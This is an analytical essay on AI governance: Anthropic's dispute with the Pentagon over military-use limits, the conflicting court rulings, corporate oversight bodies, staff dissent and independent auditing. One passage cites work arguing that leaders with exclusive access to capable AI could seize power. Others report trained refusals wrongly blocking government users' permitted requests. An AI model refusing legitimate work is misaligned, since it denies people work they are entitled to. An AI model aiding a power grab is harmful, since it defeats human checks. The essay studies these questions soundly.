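Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. It knew of the threat before it refused, so the refusal was a costlier signal than Project Glasswing, though both brought favourable publicity.

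### A limit whose author cannot see it broken

For anyone relying on the two limits, the most important finding in Lin's order is that the military's usage policy is "a purely contractual limit". The government did not contest this. Once Anthropic hands the model to the Pentagon or one of its contractors, Anthropic cannot read the prompts, change the model or switch it off. Claude Gov gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic has no access to the scores and the scoring cannot block anything. If an analyst used Claude to sift through millions of Americans' phone records, Anthropic would learn of it only if somebody told the company. It could then sue or decline to supply the next model, but it could not disable the copy in use.

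In the simple model of promise-keeping, the prospect of later losses does little to deter a customer from breaking its promise. The customer does better by keeping the promise if the gain from a breach is smaller than p·d·V/(1 − d), where p is the chance of discovery, V is the loss in each later period, and d is the discount factor. Here p is low, and V is also low because the Pentagon can buy from other vendors. With d = 0.9, V = 1 and a 5 percent chance of discovery, the expected loss is 0.05 × 0.9/0.1 = 0.45. A customer with no other reason to comply would therefore break its promise for any gain larger than about half of one period's loss.

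A lack of reported breaches is also weak evidence that the military is complying. Suppose someone thinks the military is equally likely to be keeping or breaking a limit, and that Anthropic would have a 5 percent chance of hearing about a breach within a year. After a year without news, the probability that the military is complying rises from 50 percent to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.95), or about 51 percent.

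The military has other reasons to comply. Its lawyers read contracts, inspectors general and congressional committees can examine classified programmes, and an explicit ban gives a worried officer something definite to cite. A contractual limit is worth having, but it depends mainly on the honesty of the customer's own institutions, and people often want the limit because they doubt those institutions. Sean Parnell, a Pentagon spokesman, said publicly in late February 2026 that the department wanted neither mass surveillance of Americans nor weapons without human involvement. If that is true, the limits forbid things the Pentagon would not do anyway, and a clause that nobody outside can monitor is unlikely to stop it if the statement is false.

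The Pentagon may have fought so hard over the limits on principle, but it also said that they made Claude harder to plan around. Michael reported that, in a conversation with a software vendor, an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use, and Lin found no sign that anyone at Anthropic had tried to stop it. Although the limit had blocked nothing, the executive's remark made officials wonder what Anthropic might do next time.

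A restriction that Anthropic trains into the model stays in place wherever the model is used. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic helped fix the problem. A trained refusal could work even on a network that Anthropic can't see, but the model, like a filter, often can't tell a forbidden use from a permitted one. The Pentagon also tests each version before deploying it and could reject one that refused too often.

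A developer can limit a military customer's use by contract, but the customer can break the limit without the developer noticing. A limit built into the model may hold, but the customer can then argue that the model might fail in the middle of a battle, an argument that has already succeeded in court.

Claude Gov's risk scores could be part of a solution. An inspector with a security clearance, who answered to neither Anthropic nor the unit using Claude, could review the scores and a sample of the prompts behind them, then report only whether the use had stayed within the contract. Anthropic would learn nothing about operations, and the public would no longer depend entirely on the customer's word. The inspector could still miss a carefully hidden breach, because the scoring system might not flag it.

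### Why two courts disagreed

Hegseth had made designations under two statutes, which sent challenges to different courts. In its brief, Anthropic (2026) distinguishes the designation Lin reviewed, made under a defence procurement law known as section 3252, from another made under section 4713, part of a 2018 law on federal supply chains. Congress sent challenges under the 2018 law straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, which ruled in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

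| | Judge Lin, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Government actions under review | Trump's order to all agencies, Hegseth's post, and the section 3252 designation | The exclusion of Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain under section 4713 |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise subvert it | Any of the first two, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" the product |
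| Why the government acted | Mainly to punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Whether Anthropic had a fair hearing | No, it had no chance to respond beforehand | Yes, it had prompt notice and a chance to contest the decision |
| Result | Unlawful | Lawful, by two votes to one |

Michael had warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The government no longer defended that claim in the summary judgment briefing, because Anthropic had shown that it has no access to deployed models. Instead, the government raised the concern that a future version might arrive with hidden flaws. Lin replied that any supplier's "black box" model could have such flaws, and that the Pentagon tests every version and decides when to install it. In her view, the only remaining ground unique to Anthropic was "trust".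 The government said it could not trust Anthropic because the company had been hostile in the press and had criticised the department's views.

Lin held that this was not enough, because Section 3252 is aimed at covert attacks and Anthropic had stated its position openly. She found that the government had retaliated against protected speech, denied the company due process and acted arbitrarily, but she rejected a claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. On Hawley's account, distrusting someone means expecting them to break a commitment. The Pentagon did distrust Anthropic in this sense, since it said it feared sabotage, but Lin found no articulable basis for the fear. All the evidence showed Anthropic refusing to make a commitment, which is closer to being honest than to breaking one.

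The D.C. Circuit saw a real operational risk, and Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for excluding Claude. He pointed out that Anthropic admits building restrictions into the model, that these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked, and that the dispute over the overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. The 2018 law's broader wording made this holding easier to accept, since a supplier can "manipulate" how a product works without being an adversary.

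The two courts also drew opposite conclusions from the same timeline. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes at length Katsas's argument that the Pentagon acted only when the talks failed. He argued that it had awarded Anthropic a contract even though the company had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and had kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay on the subject in January. Lin answered that the two limits had also been in place for years without causing trouble, and that the penalties came the day after Amodei publicly criticised the government's position.

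Timing alone can't establish the motive, because Amodei made his final refusal and his public criticism in the same statement. Hegseth had threatened the designation in a private meeting two days earlier and tied the threat to the contract term, which supports Katsas. Michael's memo lists Anthropic's conduct "through the press" among the reasons its risk level had risen, which supports Lin. So does the ban on unrelated business with military contractors, which would not make Claude more dependable in battle. The government later conceded that no statute authorised that ban. Lin reviewed the most extreme measures and Katsas a narrower one, so each may have been right about the motive for the actions they reviewed.

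The government's later behaviour also fits badly with a sincere fear of sabotage. Lin cites reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began using Anthropic's Mythos model in the spring. Just Security sensibly suggests that courts should defer to the military if it concludes that a model is unsuitable for sensitive operations, but not if it uses a security label to punish a company's advocacy.

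Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented from the D.C. Circuit's ruling. According to Reason, she concluded that the statute did not authorise the action, so she did not need to decide the free speech claim. Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, says nearly the opposite, that she thought Anthropic did meet the definition of a supply chain risk. This is probably a mistake, because that would be an odd reason to dissent, and because Whitford (2026), in *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*, reports that Henderson used the phrase "spectacular overreach" about the Pentagon's actions at the hearing in May.

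The rulings conflict more in their reasoning than in their effects. Lin's order does not require the Pentagon to buy Claude, and the D.C. Circuit's ruling does not revive Trump's order to other agencies or Hegseth's ban on contractors' unrelated business. Together, they let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, while the rest of the government and the contractors' other customers can keep using Claude.

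Both cases may continue. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling, before either the same three judges or the full court. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its decision when Congress's words pointed to a narrower threat.

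The D.C. Circuit had apparently not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Morse bases this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favoured the executive. These cases offer some support for the prediction, but the sample is small. In California, the government had appealed against Lin's preliminary order of March, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

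The outcome matters to every developer that sells to the government. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) objects that the ruling widens the meaning of "supply chain risk" and leaves contractors uncertain. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, has an interest in the matter, but its concern is reasonable. If the ruling stands, a developer that insists on a limit could lose its subcontracts on other companies' military projects as well as the contract under negotiation. That would make limits on military use more expensive to keep and give the Pentagon more leverage in the next negotiation.

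### What rival suppliers accepted

The Pentagon gave OpenAI an agreement worth up to $200 million in June 2025, and gave Anthropic, Google and xAI agreements of the same size in July. OpenAI had already dropped its ban on military uses, and Google had dropped its pledge not to build weapons. Hegseth's remark that other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns suggests that the Pentagon expected little resistance from them.

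OpenAI announced a deal for classified work within hours of the order against Anthropic. The contract language it published allowed "all lawful purposes", but the company said it still prohibited mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring. To support these limits, it said, the models would run only in the cloud and not on devices such as drones, OpenAI would keep control of its safety filters, and its employees with security clearances would stay involved. After critics complained that the surveillance wording was weak, the company added a clause against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

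In a memo to staff that reached the press, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the Pentagon of lying about it. He later apologised for his tone, and there is good reason to discount it, since he had just lost a customer to a competitor. His criticism still deserves an answer, and readers can check some of it against the published contract.

The criticism is most persuasive when applied to the weapons clause, which barred OpenAI's models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon writes its own policy, which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force and does not require a person to approve each strike. If the Pentagon relaxed that policy, OpenAI's limit would weaken, while Anthropic's would have stayed the same.

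OpenAI's technical safeguards are more substantial than the word "theater" implies. A drone that has lost its connection cannot use a model in a data centre, so a cloud-only rule excludes some of the most worrying weapons, though not connected ones. Cleared employees might also notice a breach, which Anthropic had no means of doing. How much they would help depends on how much classified traffic they can see and whether they could stop a use they objected to. The filters have the same weakness as trained refusals.

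Anthropic's limits were therefore more firmly worded, though OpenAI, by its own account, was better able to see how its models were used. Outsiders could not rely on a limit without both firm wording and that visibility, and neither company has shown the public that it has both.

xAI reportedly accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified systems in the week of the ultimatum. Google reportedly agreed in April to classified work for "any lawful government purpose". Its contract is said to state that the models are not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, and also that Google has no right to veto lawful operations. A statement of what a product is intended for gives the supplier a basis for complaint, but it is a long way from a ban.

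With these suppliers available, Anthropic's refusal could keep Claude out of a use without preventing the use itself. The refusal may still have had some effect, because the Pentagon would have to use a different model, which could be worse at the task, and because the argument drew far more public attention to autonomous weapons than signing quietly would have.

### Whether a private company should have a veto

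Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. His language was overheated, but the argument behind it is serious. Voters can replace a president and Congress can refuse to fund a weapon, but neither can dismiss Anthropic's chief executive. If an accountable government orders an operation that the law permits, a company that forbids it is putting its own judgment above that of lawmakers and the government.

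Thayer (2026), a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute who supported the government in the D.C. Circuit, raises a practical objection in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. Thayer thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor of critical technology keeps control over lawful military uses. Michael gave an example, saying that Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon in December that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. An officer with minutes to respond to an attack doesn't have time to wait for a company to answer.

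Declining to sell something is different from vetoing it. The Pentagon could buy from another company, and Amodei had offered to help it switch. As Lawfare puts it, the government "doesn't need extraordinary powers to break up with a vendor." A veto also requires the power to stop something, and Anthropic could not even see how the military was using Claude. Michael's phone call would have made a ban more flexible, but agreeing on exceptions in advance would be better for both sides.

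But this reply depends on the Pentagon having other suppliers, which it did because Anthropic's rivals accepted the Pentagon's terms. If every leading developer had insisted on the same limits, a handful of chief executives would have been setting national policy on autonomous weapons. Anthropic's refusal was easy to reconcile with democracy partly because it prevented little. People who hope that other developers will adopt the same limits need a better answer to Hegseth than that the Pentagon can buy elsewhere.

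One possible answer is that suppliers know things about their products that customers don't. A maker of lifting gear can refuse to certify it for carrying people without being accused of claiming a veto over construction. Amodei made this argument about autonomous weapons, telling Michael that his proposals came from an understanding of how the models behave and fail, "not second-guessing" the military's expertise. The Pentagon could reply that it tests the models itself and is used to taking risks that a civilian customer would refuse. It might reasonably prefer an unreliable defence against a drone swarm to no defence. In court, Anthropic relied on the Pentagon's tests as protection against hidden flaws, so it is slightly awkward for the company to say that the Pentagon can't judge whether Claude is fit for a weapon. But looking for sabotage is different from predicting rare mistakes in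 battle, and the civilians a mistake would kill have not agreed to the risk.

The argument from expertise is much weaker for surveillance. Claude may already be quite good at it, which is largely why Anthropic is worried. Agencies can buy location records from data brokers without a warrant, and a capable model could combine them into a detailed account of almost anybody's life. Much of this may be legal only because it was impractical when legislators wrote the rules. "All lawful uses" would then permit something no legislature chose to allow, which weakens the claim that the voters have decided.

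The best response to the argument that Anthropic could refuse because privacy law has not kept up with AI is that Congress should update the law, since Anthropic has no more authority than any citizen to decide what privacy Americans should have. The same reasoning could also justify limits that Anthropic's supporters would hate. A developer with large sales in China might decide that the law had not kept up with the dangers of escalation and forbid using its models to defend Taiwan. Anyone who thinks Anthropic was entitled to refuse should be willing to let that company refuse too, and to let the Pentagon stop buying from it.

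A developer's limits on military customers seem acceptable if it states them before the sale, defines them precisely and leaves the customer time to find a replacement. They are harder to accept if the developer adds them once the military depends on the model, or decides case by case which operations it approves of. A limit based on reliability should also include a condition for ending it, such as a test the model must pass before the military can use it in an autonomous weapon. Otherwise, a company could keep calling a use unsafe long after its real objection had become moral or political.

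## Finding who inside the company can refuse

Amodei turned down the Pentagon himself, so the episode only shows what Anthropic does when its chief executive wants to refuse. Anyone relying on the company also needs to know who could have refused if he had said yes, which might be a trust, a board committee or the staff. It helps to ask who appoints the people in each group, who can remove them, what they see, what they can stop, and whether they have ever stopped anything. A record of refusals is the best evidence that a check works. The lack of one is ambiguous, because the check may be powerless or may never have been needed.

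### What a public benefit corporation permits

In an ordinary US company, only stockholders can elect directors, remove them or sue them over their duties, so directors have good reason to put stockholders' financial interests first. In Delaware, where most large US companies are incorporated, directors who sell control of an ordinary company must seek the best price. Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, so their directors must also weigh a public purpose named in the charter and the interests of people the company affects.

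Directors of a public benefit corporation have more freedom than those of an ordinary company. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis cites Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk's offer was so high that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought him the wrong owner. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed the public's interest as well as the price.

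But the balancing duty is easy to satisfy. According to Morrison Foerster's *Delaware Court of Chancery Examines Fiduciary Duties of PBC Directors* (2026), the law protects directors whose decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning shares does not by itself make a director interested. This standard is much looser than medicine's.

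A Delaware court applied these rules in July 2026 to MPower Financing, a student lender. Its directors had approved a deal that could give two of its creditors 85 percent of the company, and stockholders complained that the board had not looked hard enough for better offers. The court dismissed the case, partly because the complaint dealt only with stockholders' financial interests and not with the other two interests the directors had to consider.

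If Anthropic's directors weakened a filter on biological questions to win customers, a challenger would have to show that the directors were poorly informed, that they had a personal stake in the decision, or that no sensible person could have agreed with it. Directors who had asked for a thorough briefing on the risks would probably be safe. The same rule would protect them if they kept the filter and gave up the customers.

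Only stockholders can bring such a case, and in a listed company they must own 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A campaign group could meet that threshold with about 22,500 Anthropic shares at the closing price on 20 November, but the potential victims of a weapon have no such claim. Anthropic acknowledged this weakness in 2023, when it explained that its legal form allows directors to consider the public but does not make them accountable to the public.

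### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust after the listing

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to provide some of that accountability. The Trust holds a special share, called Class T, with no claim on profits, and the trustees are supposed to have no financial stake in the company. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports from the final prospectus that this share lets the trustees elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. Another special share, called Class F, gives the founders a majority of the general vote, which decides the other three seats. Public stockholders therefore cannot decide any of the seats.

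Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees. Trustees now choose their own successors, for renewable one-year terms, after notifying the board's nominating committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic used an exemption from stock exchange rules to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee. The advance notice gives management a chance to object before an unwelcome trustee takes office, but not a veto.

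Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists one vacancy and four trustees in October: Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. Only Shah remained from 2023, when the trustees included Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a body for good governance and not for AI safety, which seems right. These trustees are well qualified to notice a chief executive misleading the board, but they would need help to recognize that a test of biological uplift was too easy to pass.

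Trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask the company for any help and information reasonably appropriate to their purpose, though it may withhold some material, for instance to protect customer confidentiality. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped draft the arrangement as Anthropic's lawyers, describe these terms in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Anthropic must also tell the Trust in advance about certain major steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the charter in force before the listing.

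The trustees can stop very little directly. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the prospectus denies them any authority over daily management or strategy. To block a dangerous release, they would have to persuade or replace the directors, who would then have to overrule the chief executive. That might correct a bad policy over several months, but it would probably be too slow to stop a launch planned for next week.

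Even the trustees' majority on the board has been fragile. One of the Trust's directors resigned in May 2026, and the seat was still empty in early October. That left three directors elected by the Trust and three elected by stockholders, and the charter let the chief executive break ties. The trustees could have restored their majority by filling the seat, so they were partly responsible for the delay.

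A large enough supermajority of stockholders can also change or end the Trust without the Trust's consent. When Anthropic was private, this was a safeguard for investors. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as now allowing the founders to overrule the Trust if the employees join them. Employees other than the founders receive their own class of shares, Class E, which Anthropic says carry votes only on certain matters.

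The listing therefore made the Trust safer from public stockholders but not from the founders. Public stockholders have at most 49.9 percent of the general vote, so they could not reach a supermajority alone. If the threshold were two-thirds of that vote, the founders would need the votes of only a third of the public shares. Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live* that any four of the seven founders can direct their special share. That share disappears if the group has fewer than three founders for 90 days, and the Trust would then be much stronger.

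### OpenAI's foundation and Google DeepMind's councils

OpenAI has a nonprofit above it, the OpenAI Foundation, and Google DeepMind has councils of its own senior staff.

| | Anthropic's Trust | Safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation | Google DeepMind's councils |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the members | The existing trustees | The Foundation's board | Management |
| Who can remove them | Other trustees; a stockholder supermajority can end the Trust | The Foundation's board | Management |
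| What they see | What they request, with exceptions | Safety and security practices | Internal tests and release plans |
| What they can stop | Nothing directly | A model's release | Unclear if executives disagree |
| Refusals made public | None | None | None |

The Foundation's powers date from October 2025, when OpenAI became a public benefit corporation. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, agreed not to oppose the change in return for commitments. The Foundation appoints every director of the company. Its Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if OpenAI's own thresholds would allow it, and its chair may not sit on the company's board. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not stockholders' returns.

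OpenAI's arrangement is stronger on paper than Anthropic's, because the committee can stop a particular model and OpenAI made the commitments to public officials. But nearly every director of the Foundation also sits on the company's board, so most of the people who would have to refuse a release are also responsible for the business. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, who argues that Altman selected the current board. If the agreement got in the way of a share sale, Fried would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to loosen it.

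Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council reviews projects, and its AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, considers extreme risks. Their members probably understand the models better than any outside trustee could, but they work for the company whose plans they review. DeepMind's founders wanted more separation than this. Google agreed to an ethics board when it bought the company in 2014 but never publicly named its members, and in 2021 it ended years of talks about giving DeepMind more legal independence.

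### Two boards that did refuse

OpenAI's old board had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, but it could not make the decision last. In November 2023, the directors of the nonprofit that controlled the company dismissed him, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Safety concerns were reportedly part of the reason. Nearly all of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within five days the board had agreed to take him back. The directors most concerned about safety lost their seats.

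Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker, had a similar arrangement. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, Unilever accepted independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021, those directors announced that they would not renew the licence of the company's Israeli distributor. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, seven US states sold almost $1 billion of pension fund holdings, and Unilever's market value fell by more than $20 billion over the following months. Unilever then gave the distributor permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls, and later split off its ice cream business.

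Fried and his co-author Idan Reiter conclude that the guardians in both cases hurt investors and achieved the opposite of what they wanted. The second finding matters more to somebody relying on a weapons restriction, for whom investors' losses are the price of having a check. OpenAI's directors could dismiss Altman but could not make the staff stay, and Ben & Jerry's directors could not stop Unilever from going around them. A guardian's formal powers are therefore a weaker guide than one would hope to whether a refusal would last.

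Another guardian might still succeed despite these two failures. OpenAI's directors removed a popular chief executive and barely explained why. A committee that delayed one model and published the test result behind its decision would be asking staff to accept a smaller disruption and giving them a reason to accept it.

Fried considers Anthropic's structure the better model because investors can end the Trust. He expects that trustees who know this will push the company in a certain direction but "can't go too far". That makes sense for an investor, but it is a weakness for anyone relying on a refusal, because trustees would be most likely to back down when refusing was most expensive. The founders' votes now make an investor revolt less likely, but the same reasoning applies to a revolt by the founders.

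### Staff who object, and what their shares do to them

Employees have the clearest record of stopping something, but their pressure helps a restriction only while most of them believe in it. After employees protested against Project Maven in 2018, Google let the contract lapse and pledged not to build weapons. The pledge lasted only seven years, and in 2023 OpenAI's employees used the same kind of power to get their chief executive reinstated.

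In the Pentagon case, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, their employers' competitor. Filing it took some courage, and the brief gave the judge a view from people who build similar models. But it did not stop OpenAI or Google from accepting terms that Anthropic had refused.

Resignations make concerns public, but they also remove the person most likely to object next time. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on controlling future superhuman AI, left in May 2024 and said that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". A single departure, such as Jacob Coxon's from Anthropic, is weak evidence of how many colleagues agreed.

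Former employees' silence is even harder to interpret, because companies have used money to secure it. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, promising not to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, although the shares made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the practice after journalists exposed it. In July 2024, Anthropic admitted that some of its own severance agreements had contained such clauses, and said it would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns.

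In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking companies to end such agreements and give staff an anonymous way to reach boards, regulators and independent experts. Anthropic promised later that year that staff could anonymously report breaches of its scaling policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and could take complaints about that officer to the board. OpenAI set up a hotline. These channels are useful for catching a careless manager but much less useful when the chief executive has approved the conduct, so whistleblowers also need legal protection. Anthropic's promise to show its unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees may help more, because employees can't object to something they don't know about.

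Employees who own a lot of stock can lose a lot of money by objecting. An employee who holds $10 million of stock and reveals a problem that lowers the share price by 10 percent loses $1 million, before any retaliation. Lichtenberg reports that each Anthropic founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price of $83. The founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their holdings, which would still leave each of them about $4 billion. Even with the pledge, a founder who wants to fund good causes has a reason to want a high share price, because it leaves more to give.

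Wealth can also make people independent, since somebody with $10 million can afford to resign. The listing helps because former employees of a private company often need its cooperation to sell their shares, whereas Anthropic's staff can sell on the open market once any restrictions on selling expire. Employees waiting to receive more shares still have a strong reason to stay and keep quiet. The listing will probably make it easier for long-serving staff to leave in protest but do little for newer ones.

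Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic planned for the employees' special shares to break ties on some corporate issues. This would give staff a formal role that few companies offer. But if Mowshowitz is right, employees could use that role to help the founders overrule the Trust, in a vote that could affect the employees' own wealth.

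### Who can use the unrestricted model

Most restrictions apply to customers. Some people inside the company need a version of the model that does not refuse, because nobody can measure how dangerous a model is while safeguards block its answers. Anthropic's 2025 uplift trial used such a version of Opus 4. An employee with access to one could ask for help with a pathogen or a cyberattack without having to get past any filter.

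The company can reduce the risk of serious misuse by giving fewer people access. For illustration, if each person had a one in 100,000 chance of attempting it in a given year, the yearly risk would be about 0.5 percent with 500 people and about 0.05 percent with 50. The real probabilities are unknown, but limiting access would lower this risk and also the risk of an intruder taking over an employee's account.

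Somebody also has to notice the misuse. A developer can log every prompt to an unrestricted model, require two people to approve unusual work, and send alerts to a reviewer outside the user's team. These measures would probably catch a junior researcher, but they are much weaker against an executive who can change the logging or dismiss the reviewer. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) argues that a few leaders with exclusive access to very capable AI could use it to seize power, partly because AI could replace the staff who would otherwise have refused to help.

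Developers publish little about any of this, and the security standard that Anthropic narrowed in 2025 left out sophisticated insiders. A developer could publish how many people can use a model without its safeguards, who reviews their logs, and how many cases of misuse the reviewers found in the past year. This information would not help an attacker much. A board that had never asked for it would be a poor check on insiders.

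### The case against relying on Anthropic's governance

The AI safety campaigner Mikhail Samin makes the most thorough case against Anthropic in *Unless its governance is changed, Anthropic is untrustworthy* (2025). Samin argues that Anthropic's leaders privately assured people it would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities and then broke that assurance, that the company lobbied to weaken safety laws while presenting itself as their supporter, and that it quietly dropped commitments from its scaling policy. Samin also argues that nobody inside the company could reliably hold its leaders to the mission, and that its Long-Term Benefit Trust might prove weak. An earlier essay, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, made the narrower complaint that stockholders could overrule the trustees on terms the company had not disclosed.

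Anthropic has answers to much of this. It has long maintained that good safety research requires the most capable models, and that it can encourage other companies to behave well only if it succeeds commercially. It endorsed California's AI transparency law in 2025. It calls the Trust an experiment and defends the supermajority rule as a way to correct mistakes in an untested design. Defenders can also point to its costly refusal of the Pentagon's terms, which is hard to explain if its leaders care only about growth.

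The refusal is good evidence about the leaders, but it doesn't resolve the complaint about governance. Amodei refused the Pentagon, and management decided to withhold Mythos Preview and to delay the next model in November. Nobody had to overrule the founders in these cases. The founders could change their minds, so these good decisions are weak evidence about what would happen if they made a bad one.

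The complaint was harder to answer because, for more than three years after Anthropic set up the Trust, outsiders could not read the agreement that governs it. *Anthropic's corporate structure* called for the company to publish both this agreement and a separate voting agreement that might affect how trustees choose directors. Publishing them would let outsiders see exactly who can overrule the trustees, but it would not give the trustees more power. Anthropic could give them more power by letting the Trust halt a release directly, as OpenAI's safety committee can, and the founders would not have to give up any votes over the rest of the business.

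## Judging the independence of outside inspectors

Directors and trustees can act on a danger only if they know about it, and they mostly hear about it from staff whose work they might have to stop. An outside inspector is a private or government body, independent of the developer, that tests the developer's models or examines its practices. It gives directors and trustees, and sometimes the public, another source of information. Inspection makes a broken promise more likely to be discovered, so even a company that cares only about its own interests has more reason to keep its word. The strength of that incentive depends on what the inspector can see, whether it would report a breach, and whether it could publish the report.

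### Who chooses, who pays and who edits

A developer that chooses its own inspector can choose a lenient one, and an inspector that depends on the developer's fees has a reason to be lenient without being asked. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers to pay all its outside assessors, some decline, and payment never depends on the results. This rules out paying for a favourable verdict, but an assessor may still be lenient in the hope of getting more work.

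Control over publication can matter more than money. The same document reprints extracts from OpenAI's contracts for testing models before release. Assessors needed OpenAI's written approval to publish, and their own results were classed as confidential. An assessor who found before a launch that a filter for bioweapon questions didn't work could not tell the public without OpenAI's permission. OpenAI did let several assessors publish after it reviewed their work for confidentiality and accuracy, but readers could not know whether it had refused others.

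A narrower right to remove secrets is reasonable, since a full report on a filter's weak points would help attackers. The inspector's independence then depends partly on who decides what counts as secret, whether the inspector may reveal that something is missing, and whether the developer can end the arrangement. An inspector that could lose its access next month has to weigh each criticism against what it might learn by staying.

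### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on how to choose and pay inspectors comes from pollution audits of factories. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Gujarat required plants with a high potential to pollute to have a private auditor measure their emissions every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

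The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a reformed audit system for two years. These plants no longer chose their auditors, who were randomly assigned and paid a fixed fee from a common pool. Technical staff returned to some plants and repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate reports.

The old system was largely corrupt. Auditors reported that 7 percent of plants broke the limit for particles in the air, but independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors under the reformed system were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a reading complied. Plants responded by cutting pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants.

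The changes probably reinforced each other. Suppose an honest report costs an auditor future business worth F, while a false one costs L if a re-check exposes it, which happens with probability q. The auditor is better off reporting honestly if F < qL. With F = 3 and L = 10, re-checks would have to expose more than 30 percent of false reports. If plants can't choose their auditors and don't pay them directly, F falls close to zero, and occasional re-checks are enough. We can't tell from the trial how much each change contributed, because the reformed plants got all of them together.

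Some auditors worked under both systems and reported more truthfully under the reformed one, so their honesty depended on the arrangement and not just on their character. This is the lesson that applies most directly to AI, where an inspector's terms of engagement matter even if it has a good reputation.

Other parts of the trial are harder to copy. A technician can measure the same chimney again, but nobody has an equally settled way to measure uplift. Gujarat's regulator could also shut down plants that broke the limits, which is presumably why the dirtiest plants cut their pollution once their auditors started telling the truth.

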